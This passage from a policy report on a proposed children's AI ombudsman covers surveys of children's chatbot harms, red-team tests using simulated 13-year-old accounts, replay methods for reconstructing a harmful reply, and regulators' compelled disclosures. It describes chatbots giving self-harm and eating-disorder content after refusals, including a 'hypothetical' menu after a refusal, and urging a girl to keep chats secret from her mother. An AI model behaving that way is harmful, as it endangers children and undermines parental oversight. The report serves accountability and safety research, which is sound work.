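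Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17, so one in five users would be roughly 400,000 children. That estimate is uncertain because the sample came from an online panel of survey volunteers, the children described their own experiences, and the category is broad enough to include a chatbot that "tried to boss you around". Some children may also have kept quiet about worse things because a parent was nearby. But even if only one in a hundred of the 400,000 complained, an ombudsman would receive 4,000 complaints.

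Most children who have had negative feelings because of a chatbot would probably not complain. The researchers asked the 717 children who had ever felt this way how often they had talked to a real person about it. Only 6% had done so every time, and 27% had never done so. Teenagers were less likely than 10- to 12-year-olds to have told anyone at least some of the time (59% against 73%). The question didn't distinguish between telling a parent and telling a friend, and a friend is unlikely to contact an ombudsman. Of the 717 children, 46% had at least sometimes told the chatbot itself how they felt.

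Many children also don't know where to report a problem. When asked how many of the chatbots they used had an option to report content, 52% of users were unsure and 16% said that none did. Even among those who had had a potentially harmful interaction, only half knew of a reporting option on any chatbot they had used. The published results do not include how many had ever used a reporting option.

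This is the second place where the comparison with a children's ombudsman fails. The existing offices can manage with very few complaints from children because parents complain on their behalf. With chatbots, especially companion chatbots, parents often don't know there is anything to complain about until the child tells them.

### Why a child might keep quiet

Some of this silence is unimportant. Confusion was the most common bad feeling in the Australian survey, at 36% of users, and few children would bother to tell anyone that a chatbot had confused them. Herbert and colleagues do not give the children's reasons for keeping quiet about more serious things, but other answers suggest a few.

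One reason children might not complain is attachment, since few want to report a friend to a government office. In a British survey for Internet Matters' *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), 35% of children who had used chatbots said that talking to one felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. One in eight users talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. *Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions and found that most thought the companions understood, though users are probably more likely to think so than non-users.

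Most children seem to treat a chatbot as a tool, and would probably complain about it as readily as about any other. In the American survey, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". When researchers asked young people to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of those aged 9 to 12 chose YouTube. Attachment to chatbots is a problem for a minority, but that minority probably includes many of the children an AI ombudsman most needs to hear from.

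A child may also not recognise the exchange as harmful. A message such as "Your mum wouldn't understand" can feel like sympathy. In the Australian survey, 62% of users said a chatbot had made them feel reassured or proved right. Sometimes no single message is bad enough to report. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers risks that come from how a conversation develops over time, according to Children of the Digital Age. For example, a child might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends, receive sensible answers, and gradually stop talking to the friends.

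Children may also avoid complaining because they fear losing access. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, including 36% of nine-year-olds. An 11-year-old who complained would have to reveal an account that the company ought to close. An older child might expect a worried parent to take away the phone. Most complaints about schools don't carry a comparable risk, because a child who complains about a teacher still has a right to an education.

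Finally, some children are hiding more from their parents than their use of a chatbot. Of the gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers in the Australian survey who had used chatbots, 31% had experienced a potentially harmful interaction, compared with 16% of their straight peers. They were also far more likely to have told a chatbot about their sexuality (26% against 5%) or shared secrets with it (29% against 10%). The percentages are imprecise because the group included only 86 teenagers, but the differences are large. If a complaint led a parent to the chat log, the parent could learn what the teenager had told the chatbot in confidence, and that could do more damage than the chatbot did.

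### The UN's requirements for complaint systems

In *General Comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained how the Convention applies to the digital environment. In paragraph 44, the committee asks states to ensure that remedies, in court and outside it, are widely known and readily available to all children and their representatives. It says complaint systems should be free, safe, confidential, responsive, child-friendly and available in accessible formats. States should also allow collective complaints, including class actions, and give children legal or other help.

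An ombudsman could meet most of this easily. Existing offices don't charge, and many already know how to interview a child. Becoming widely known is harder, as England's commissioner discovered. Collective complaints would suit chatbots particularly well, because one set of hidden instructions can affect thousands of children in the same way. A joint complaint would let the office examine those instructions without focusing on one child's conversations.

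Confidentiality is the most awkward requirement, because paragraph 44 does not specify from whom the complaint should be kept confidential. Keeping a child's name from the press is simple, but keeping the complaint from the child's parents would mean dropping the Irish duty to inform them. An AI ombudsman should keep older children's complaints from their parents unless the child is in serious danger. It should explain this exception before the child writes anything, since a child who discovers it halfway through will not trust the office again.

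A child-friendly form would also have to let children complain without proving harm or naming its type. The questions could cover what the chatbot wrote, how the child felt, and who else is allowed to know.

### Complaints by other people

The simplest remedy is to let more adults complain. Parents would remain the largest group, and many children go to them. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the 6,000 British teenagers surveyed still relied heavily on their parents when something went wrong online. Google sells a chatbot and has an interest in parents handling such problems, but the result is consistent with the Australian finding that most children who felt bad told somebody at least sometimes. Youth workers and helplines should also be able to complain, as teachers and doctors already can in Ireland, because a teenager may tell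 a school counsellor something they would not tell a parent.

The risk to the child's privacy is greatest when a parent complains. Because the ombudsman could demand the chat log, a parent could use a complaint to read months of the child's private conversations. The office should therefore let anyone suitable start a case but normally require the child's permission before reading the log, much as Norway's ombudsman needs permission to take up a case. It would then tell the parent its conclusions about the product without passing on the conversation.

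If the child refused, the office could still question the company and test the chatbot, but it would know less about what happened to that child. That seems acceptable with a 15-year-old, but with a 10-year-old the parent's view should count for much more.

### Investigations without a complaint

An ombudsman could open an investigation on its own initiative, without anyone having to complain. The Australian survey, in which 8% of young users reported that chatbots tried to keep them talking, would be reason enough to ask the largest companies how their products respond when a child says goodbye. Such an investigation would not reveal anything about a particular child to a parent or require a child to risk losing an account.

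It also suits the slow harms that children don't notice, because an office could look for them across thousands of conversations, while a child sees only one. But officials, or their software, would have to search children's private messages without permission. In Australia, 12% of users had told a chatbot things they had told nobody else. Removing names would do little to hide a child's identity when the messages mention a school, a friend and a diagnosis. The office should start with the company's own counts and with test accounts run by adults, and ask for real conversations only when those leave a serious question unanswered.

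The main weakness is that such investigations don't help individual children. An investigation into how chatbots handle goodbyes might improve a product for millions of children without helping a girl who is already isolated, so an ombudsman would still need a way to take individual complaints.

### Reporting inside the chatbot

A report button could provide that route while the child is upset, without requiring a parent. It could attach the relevant messages, the date and the software version, so the child wouldn't have to explain them. It could also appear when a child tells the chatbot that something it wrote was upsetting, which nearly half of the Australian children with bad feelings had done at some point.

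Such reports now go to the company, which has an incentive to treat them as customer feedback. The child should be able to send the same report to the ombudsman with one more tap, choosing how much of the conversation to include. Companies should also have to give the ombudsman regular totals, so that it can see when complaints about one product suddenly rise. Australia's online safety codes already require services to give users clear ways to report problems. New codes covering AI services and age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, five days after the survey ended, so the survey cannot show whether children now find the buttons more easily.

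A report button would do little for children who see nothing wrong, and most others wouldn't use it if doing so had consequences at home. Some companies offer alerts to parents. These have failed in tests, but even a reliable alert would discourage complaints if it told parents that their child had made one. The company should keep reports out of any parental account and should not use them as grounds for closing the child's account. The second rule is hard to reconcile with a minimum age of 13 when the child is younger than that. The fairest compromise may be to let the ombudsman receive a report from an 11-year-old without telling the company whose it is, although the company could sometimes work that out from the messages.

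## Tests with simulated child accounts, and how a harmful reply can be reconstructed

An ombudsman can test a chatbot without waiting for a child to report a bad conversation. Adults can register an account with a child's age, ask difficult questions and keep the answers. Campaign groups and researchers have run many tests with these simulated child accounts, and the results make up much of the public evidence on how chatbots respond to minors. The tests show what a chatbot wrote, but not what led to the reply or how often real children receive similar ones.

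### Four accounts for 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until 2026, tested ChatGPT from 13 to 16 October 2026 for its report *Safety Not Found*. The fullest public description of the method outside that report is in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers registered four free accounts to simulated 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They asked the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

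They judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then went back to the 71 questions that had produced safe answers, kept trying for up to 20 minutes on each, and got harmful answers to 49 of them. That brought the total to 98 of the 120 tests, or 82%.

These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as harmful. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), an answer was harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or if it made the behaviour look normal or attractive, even if it also included a warning or a helpline number. For example, ChatGPT said it could not design a menu around an extreme calorie limit, but then supplied a hypothetical one. The rule is defensible because a child with an eating disorder can follow the menu and ignore the warning. But a narrower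 definition of harm, or one that gave credit for warnings, would have produced lower percentages.

OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products. Inconsistent testing would undermine a ranking of ChatGPT against its competitors, but not the finding that ChatGPT gave these answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds. An ombudsman would have to take the objection more seriously than a campaign group does, because a public office that asked one company harder questions than another would be treating them unfairly.

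The group also has an interest in the result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's claim that its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. That is a reason to check the group's method, but some of its choices favoured OpenAI. When the company paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, the researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe.

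### Alerts to parents

In the same test, the researchers checked whether OpenAI warns parents, as it has promised to do. They linked each teenager's account to a parent's account in the same country and left both unused for at least a day before starting. OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, including signs of disordered eating. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent. If they do, the parent receives a warning but not the conversation.

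The British parent received one alert and the Irish parent received two. In both countries, the first alert arrived within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended. No parent received an alert about eating disorders or drugs, even though half of the first answers about eating disorders were harmful.

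Another test, published a few weeks earlier, had found even fewer alerts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for 13- to 17-year-olds, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents without triggering an alert. They received alerts only on accounts where they had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two alerts for 450 prompts. The institute suspects that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager writes.

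OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the institute may have finished most of its testing before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). OpenAI said the controls take several hours to start working after a parent links an account (송, *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*, 2026). Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

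Neither explanation fits all the results. If alerts needed weeks of history, the British and Irish accounts in the October test should not have produced any within 15 minutes. If the only problem was a delay of a few hours, the American and Canadian accounts should have produced alerts, because at least a day had passed. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, the reviewers may have judged similar conversations differently, or different rules may apply to American and Canadian accounts.

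People outside OpenAI can't tell which of these possibilities is true because they can't see which conversations reached a reviewer. An ombudsman with investigative powers could ask for the four accounts' records and probably settle the matter within hours. This is a stronger argument for giving the office those powers than the 82% figure, which the researchers obtained without them.

### Tests of other versions and products

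The Youth AI Safety Institute's work is also unusual because it compared results over time. The institute ran its full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some protections had got worse. After the launch, it failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four of the mental health conversations that warranted it.

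The institute sets a pass mark of 95% for five severe kinds of harm, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. The threshold is a private organisation's choice, and others could reasonably want 99% or 99.99%, but publishing a pass mark lets a company know in advance what counts as failure.

Two American campaign groups, the HEAT Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, tested Character.AI in 2025 for *"Darling Please Come Back Soon"*. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 of the app's characters and recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming or sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions. The conversations were longer and more natural than a list of questions, which makes them better suited to testing a companion chatbot, because the harm may develop gradually. They are also harder to repeat,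 because each tester was replying to what the character had just written.

The number of incidents per hour in the 50 hours of testing can't be compared directly with the 41% for ChatGPT, which is a share of answers, and the researchers also defined harm differently. JCOTS cites an academic comparison in which companion chatbots responded appropriately to far fewer adolescent emergencies than general chatbots did. That comparison is better evidence that companion products are riskier, because it applied the same standard to both.

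The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), an academic test by a Canadian research group called the Media Ecosystem Observatory, covered more harms but did not focus on children. The observatory made 420 multi-step attempts to obtain harmful content from chatbots in English and French. It tested six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill, leaving out child sexual abuse material because possessing it is illegal. Some systems produced harmful content in under 2% of attempts, and the most permissive consumer product did so in roughly two-thirds. An app also inherits the basic safety of the model it runs on, whatever the app's brand.

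That spread matters for an ombudsman because a company whose chatbot fails thirty times as often as another's can't easily excuse the difference with the common, and true, claim that no chatbot is perfectly safe.

### What the tests can't tell anyone

A test with a simulated child account can prove that a failure is possible. If ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to an account registered to a 13-year-old, it can give one to a real 13-year-old. This proof is enough for some purposes. For example, a company that has promised parents that such a failure can't happen has to withdraw the promise.

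This kind of test can't establish how often real children get such answers, because the researchers picked difficult questions and kept going after a refusal, which most children don't do. The same 41% failure rate in the test could correspond to very different rates in real use. If one in 1,000 teenagers' conversations resembled the test questions, and ChatGPT failed at the same rate in them, about four conversations in 10,000 would go wrong. If only one in 100,000 resembled them, about four in a million would. OpenAI has the conversations needed to work out the real figure. It published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

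The tests can also make a product look safer than it is. Common Sense Media found in an earlier assessment that ChatGPT performed well in short conversations but its safeguards weakened in long ones. A test that opens a new conversation for each question would miss this. Tests that use accounts registered to 13-year-olds also miss children who lie about their age. When the institute's testers registered as adults, their accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. An 11-year-old who claims to be 18 may therefore get the adult product.

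Results from different tests don't form a trend, even when the same group tests the same model. In *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, as it was then called, judged 638 of 1,200 answers from GPT-4o harmful, or 53%. Later that year it sent 120 prompts each to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). This time it judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers and 53% of GPT-5's harmful, according to a summary by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission programme.

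Luck could also explain the gap between the two models. If both had the same underlying failure rate, two sets of 120 independent answers would differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in eight. In the same comparison, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be luck.

An ombudsman should repeat each test prompt, as researchers did in the first 2025 test. They sent each of 60 prompts to the model 20 times to see whether its answers were consistent, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. They used the API, which lets programmers send text to a model without using the ordinary app. This makes repetition easy, but it may leave out the instructions and filters that a child's account would have. An investigator therefore needs the company's records to find out how the app behaved in one child's conversation.

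### The records behind one reply

Suppose an ombudsman wants to know how a companion chatbot came to tell the 14-year-old girl in the earlier example to keep their chats secret from her mother. The natural method is replay, which means running the recorded conversation many times on the same version of the chatbot to see how often it gives the same kind of reply. The girl's phone does not hold enough information for this, because software assembles the chatbot's input from several places and picks each word partly by chance. The company would have to hand over everything in this table, or use it to run the replay for the ombudsman.

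| Record | What it contains | What the investigator could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Every message in order, with times | The conversation that led up to the reply |
| Model version | The exact model in use at that moment, with all its later training | Blaming the current model for an old one's reply, or the reverse |
| Hidden instructions | The system prompt for that character and account on that day | Missing an instruction that made secrecy likely |
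| Memory | Notes or extracts from earlier chats that the software added | Missing something the girl wrote weeks before |
| Filter decisions | What each filter checked, its score, and the score needed to block a message | Confusing a filter that missed the message with one that was off |
| Sampling settings | The rules for picking a word from the model's probabilities | Making a rare reply look impossible, or a common one look rare |

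The model version alone is not enough to reconstruct a harmful reply, as ChatGPT for Teens shows. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, it is a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, not a separate app or model. OpenAI introduced it gradually, so two 15-year-olds could have used the same model on the same day in August and received different protection. An investigator would need to know which features were on for the child who complained.

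The sampling settings are the easiest to overlook. The most important is the temperature, a number that controls how often the software picks unlikely words. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At 1, it uses the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares each probability and scales the results so they add up to 100%.

In the earlier example of a reply that began "You should", the next word was 70 times as likely to be "tell" as "hide". At a temperature of 0.5, "tell" would be 4,900 times as likely, and "hide" would appear about once in 5,000 replies instead of once in 100. A company that replayed the conversation at this lower temperature could truthfully report that it had tried 100 times and seen nothing wrong.

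Replaying a conversation will rarely reproduce the original reply word for word. The software chooses words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. A company that had saved the seed and everything else the replay needs could, in principle, produce exactly the same reply. But computers process many users' messages together, which can cause tiny rounding differences. These can change a word, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

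The company can check more directly by feeding the reply the girl received back into the model and reading the probability of each word, given everything before it. This can show where the reply went wrong. For example, every word may have been likely except one, which had a 1% chance. But this check cannot measure how often the chatbot encourages secrecy, because the same message can be written in thousands of ways and any particular wording is extremely unlikely. A 30-word reply in which every word had a 50% chance would appear about once in a billion tries, even if nearly every reply carried the same message. To measure how often the message appears, the investigator has to run the conversation repeatedly and judge the replies.

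Replay also examines one reply at a time. If the girl had received a different message in week two, she would have written something else in week three, and there is no way to find out what. The ombudsman could replay many separate points in the four months and see whether the replies grew more possessive, but could not establish how the conversation would have gone with a safer chatbot.

### How updates destroy the evidence

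A company's routine updates can make replay impossible, even if the company doesn't intend to hide anything. The app's notes about the girl also change as she keeps chatting. Six weeks after the harmful reply, the chat log may be the only item in the table that still exists unchanged.

Even expert testers have this problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute could compare ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teenage version only because it had happened to test it in July. If it had started in September, it could not have tested the earlier version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, and by the time the results came out in March, several companies said they had already made changes, according to a news article reposted on the blog techbargains6 (2026). Fast repairs are good for children, but later investigators can no longer test the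 chatbots as they were.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose a chat log, and a regulator can compel written answers, but neither can recover a version of the chatbot the company has deleted. The duty to preserve versions therefore has to exist before anyone complains.

This duty need not be very expensive. A company would keep one copy of each model it releases, along with the instructions and filter settings in use on each date, and label every reply with a version number. The same copy would serve for every child who used that version. The company would have to be able to run an old version on request for as long as families can still complain, but would not have to keep it available to the public.

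Conversations, however, should stay under the ordinary deletion rules until someone complains, because an archive of everything children have told chatbots would be a serious danger to them. Once someone does complain, the company should freeze the log, the memory and the filter decisions for that account. A child's report inside the app should automatically have the same effect, because companies can't be relied on to notice such reports. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that nearly all of its own reports of harmful content went unanswered.

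Companion apps are harder to preserve because many run on another company's model. The app's owner could keep all its characters and filters and still lose the model when the supplier retires it. A preservation rule would have to bind both companies, or require the app's owner to use only suppliers that keep old versions.

### How many replays are enough

Once it has the records, the ombudsman still has to decide how many times to run the conversation. Suppose a harmful reply occurs once in 2,000 runs. The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic would apply to any chatbot.

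Each run has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of being harmless. The chance that 100 runs in a row are all harmless is that fraction multiplied by itself 100 times:

(1,999 ÷ 2,000)^100 ≈ 0.951

So 100 replays have only about a 4.9% chance of showing the harmful reply even once. The chance increases slowly with more replays.

| Replays | Chance of at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
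| 2,000 | 63% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 2,000 conversations of a certain kind, testers need to replay such a conversation about 6,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A company could run 100 tests, find nothing, and release the product. If children then had ten million such conversations a month, the chatbot would send them about 5,000 harmful replies every month.

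The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. If 100 replays are all harmless, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a chatbot that failed 3% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20. Over ten million conversations, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful replies. When a company says it could not reproduce a harmful reply, an ombudsman should therefore always ask how many times it tried. Testing with simulated child accounts has the same weakness. The October test of ChatGPT tried each first question four times, which was enough to find failures that happen 41% of the time but would almost certainly have missed one that happens once in 2,000.

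Measuring the rate takes more work than finding one example. To estimate it to within about a fifth, the ombudsman would need to see roughly 100 harmful replies, which means about 200,000 replays. A large chatbot company already produces far more replies than that every day, but no office could read all 200,000. Software would have to sort them first. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would flag about 200 harmless replies along with the 100 harmful ones. Two or three staff could read those 300 replies in a few days and discard the false alarms. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies, since the software could miss harmful ones.

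The estimate of 5,000 is uncertain because it assumes that all ten million conversations carry the same risk as the one on record. The risk will be much higher in some conversations and close to zero in others, depending on what the child writes. The ombudsman would do better to replay a varied set of conversations than to repeat one girl's conversation 200,000 times.

### From a decision to a failure rate

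Zach's school could give a reason for its decision, but a chatbot's reply is randomly selected from the many it could have given, and another attempt might have produced a harmless one. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only how likely the harmful sentence was, say one in 2,000, and not why it appeared that time.

The useful findings are therefore how often the system fails and which of the company's choices affect that rate. Replaying the conversation is a very good way to establish both, because the investigator can change one thing and run it again. Suppose the character's hidden instructions include a line telling it to treat the relationship as special and private. With that line, 30 of 6,000 replays urge the girl to keep secrets from her mother, compared with 2 of 6,000 without it. The ombudsman could then report that the line makes such messages about 15 times as common, ask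 who wrote it and what they expected it to do, and recommend removing it.

A person wrote the line, somebody approved it, and both can explain why. Their decision affected everyone who talked to the character, not only the girl, and the ombudsman can judge it much as an existing office judges a school's policy. An AI ombudsman would even have better evidence, because it could rerun the conversations with the line changed, while no children's ombudsman can rerun a school year under a different policy to see whether fewer pupils come to harm.

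The ombudsman would still have to decide how rare such messages must be. The Center for Countering Digital Harm would allow none. "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once," it said when it published its October test. No current chatbot could meet that standard, so if the ombudsman adopted it, every company would be at fault and the careful ones would get no credit.

The ombudsman would do better to start by replaying similar conversations on several companies' products and asking the worst performers why they can't match the best. It could also ask whether a known and affordable change would have lowered the rate of harmful replies, and whether the company had measured that rate before release. It could do all this without anyone deciding how many harmful messages to children are acceptable, though parliament may eventually have to decide that.

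### Whether this is new

A sceptic could reply that ombudsmen have investigated systems for decades. When hundreds of families wait too long for an assessment, an ombudsman examines a sample of files, works out how common the delay is, and criticises the staffing or the rules, without looking for the official who delayed each one. Some ombudsmen have investigated software too. In 2017 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the government's automated system for recovering welfare payments, later known as Robodebt, in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. The system spread people's yearly income evenly across the year to work out whether they owed money.

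This argument is largely right about method. An office that can take a fair sample and trace a pattern back to a policy has most of the skills it would need, and could hire statisticians. The argument is less convincing about individual complaints. In both examples, the investigator can show that a single case went wrong. A family waited 14 months when the law allowed three. With Robodebt, anyone could redo the calculation using a person's payslips, and the same income would always give the same debt. The systemic finding combines many cases, each of which could have been upheld on its own. A single chatbot reply can also be harmful, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the company was careless or was careful but unlucky.

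Hospital infections are a closer parallel. Investigators may never learn whose hands carried the bacteria to a particular patient, so they compare infection rates between wards and check whether staff followed hygiene rules. An investigation of a chatbot would have to work in almost exactly the same way. But health inspectors and infection specialists usually investigate hospital infections, using standard definitions and regular counts that hospitals have to keep, and a children's ombudsman typically relies on their figures. An AI ombudsman would have no such figures unless a law made companies produce them, and it would need to be partly an inspectorate itself.

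The mother in the example would get a different kind of answer from the one Zach's mother got. The ombudsman could tell her how often the character urges children to keep secrets, which instruction made that more likely, and whether the company has removed that instruction. She would probably also want to know why her daughter got the message. The explanation would be what the girl had written, the company's instructions, and otherwise chance.

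## What regulators learned by compelling chatbot companies to answer

A tester who gets a sexual reply from a companion chatbot can't tell from the reply alone whether a filter missed it or the company had no filter. The company knows, and some regulators can make it answer. Regulators in Australia, the United States and Italy have used such powers on chatbot companies. Their results suggest how much an AI ombudsman could achieve by asking questions, even if it couldn't fine anyone for an unsafe product.

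### Australia's questions to four companion apps

On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices under section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021 to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* (2026) explains that this section lets the regulator demand a one-off report on how a service meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, and publish a summary. When it sent the notices, eSafety warned that companies that failed to comply risked a court case and a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

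eSafety asked each company how it checked ages, enforced its rules, trained and tested its models, and screened both what users typed and what the chatbot replied. It also asked how many people worked on safety and how often each screening tool made mistakes. The questions covered July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (March 2026) summarises the replies.

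| Company | Staff working on safety | When it detected self-harm in a user's message | Checks on the chatbot's replies | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Directed the user to help | All relevant models | Added age checks for Australians and removed open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 6.5 | No referral to help, according to eSafety | All relevant models except one | Ended free access in Australia |
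| Chub AI | None | Did not look for it | None | Blocked Australian users |
| Nomi | None dedicated to it, out of 7 employees | No referral to help | Some models | Promised further age checks |

No company had robust age checks. The companies relied on the age a user typed at sign-up or on app store ratings, and Apple's store enforced its ratings only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Chai did nothing even when it found a user below its minimum age. A tester could have discovered most of this by opening an account. Anyone in Australia who searched Chub AI for certain restricted characters could also have seen the message "Please use a VPN" (software that can hide a user's location).

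The companies' answers revealed gaps in their filters. On its main model, Nomi checked neither users' messages nor the chatbot's replies for pornography. Chub AI did not check any replies. It chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but had no way to confirm that they didn't produce it. The outside company that ran one of Chai's models checked users' messages but not the replies.

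Nomi applied no filter to its main model that summer, so if the model sent a sexual message to a 13-year-old, no filter had failed. The comparison with a children's ombudsman holds up well here, because somebody at the company had decided how to screen that model and an ombudsman could ask why, as the Irish office asked Zach's school why it had moved his assistant.

Character.AI had the strongest protections of the four, but some of them depended on users telling the truth about their age. It screened messages and replies in both its adult and under-18 versions, but the two had different rules for referring users to help. The adult version made a referral only if the user's message matched a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, while in the under-18 version the software that checked the chatbot's replies could also trigger one. A 14-year-old who had registered as an adult and wrote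 "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" would have got a referral only if the list included that phrase or something close to it.

### What the answers left out

eSafety learned very little about how often the companies' safeguards failed, although it did ask. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that it used other measures, including precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches. These are sensible measures, but the published summary contains no figures for them, and eSafety did not comment on how well any of the tools worked.

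Another problem is that a company can improve its record on user reports by having fewer rules, because eSafety asked how many reports each company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service. Character.AI had confirmed 642 reports about self-harm worldwide in three months, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so such content did not breach them.

The staffing figures are also hard to judge. eSafety considered Character.AI's team of 37, including 16 moderators, small for its number of users. The moderators handled 5,333 confirmed reports about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography, or fewer than four per moderator per day. That rate may understate their workload, because the total leaves out reports that the company rejected and anything that its software flagged.

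The summary also appears to contradict itself about Chai. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm, but elsewhere quotes Chai's claim that a special model took over in such cases and supplied "resources and de-escalation". Perhaps eSafety did not think those resources amounted to a referral, but the summary gives no explanation. A tester with a Chai account could probably have settled the question within a few hours, but eSafety carried out no technical tests or independent research to verify the companies' answers.

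### What the companies did next

eSafety called the companies' later changes positive developments, and it is easy to credit the notices for all of them. The dates suggest a more complicated explanation.

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before the formal notice. eSafety had already been in contact with the company about protecting children, which may have been enough to prompt the block, but the company could also see stricter rules coming. Chai ended free access on 8 March 2026, probably because new codes took effect the next day. The codes required chatbots to protect children from sexual and self-harm material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for ignoring a direction to comply. Character.AI introduced its age checks in early 2026, when the same deadline was approaching and families in the United States were suing it.

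After the period covered by the notice, Nomi added a permanent hidden instruction telling every character to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Of the changes companies made, this one looks most like a response to the questions themselves. The instruction was easy to add, and a company might well add it after having to write down that it had no such safeguard. This is only a guess, because the new codes also applied to Nomi and may have prompted the change.

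The information in the summary was obtained through the power to compel answers, but companies made the biggest changes to their products as fines for unsafe products were approaching. An ombudsman who could compel answers but not impose fines could have obtained the same information, but should expect fewer changes. Larger companies may also be harder to embarrass into making changes. According to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026), a later eSafety report on sexual extortion found that many platforms had declined to close serious gaps even though suitable technology was available.

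Even the power to ask questions was backed by a penalty, the A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. An AI ombudsman would need something similar, or most companies could ignore it. A court, rather than the ombudsman, could punish a company for refusing to answer, much as Norwegian courts already settle disputes over their ombudsman's demands. The ombudsman would still be unable to punish a company for having a bad product, which is the limit that matters for its independence from regulators.

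### The American study of companion chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has published far less than eSafety, although it asked for far more information. In September 2025 its three commissioners voted unanimously to question seven companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC (2025) named Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Only Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, also received an Australian notice.

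The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered items and gave each company 45 days to reply. It defines a companion product broadly enough to include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Among other things, each company had to supply:

- the hidden instructions and filters behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group
- monthly revenue from each product, broken down by users' ages
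- how long users of each age spend with the chatbot, including the heaviest 5%
- documents showing how it decided how much sexual conversation to allow with minors
- every safety measure that it had considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them
- all documents about concerns raised by its own staff.

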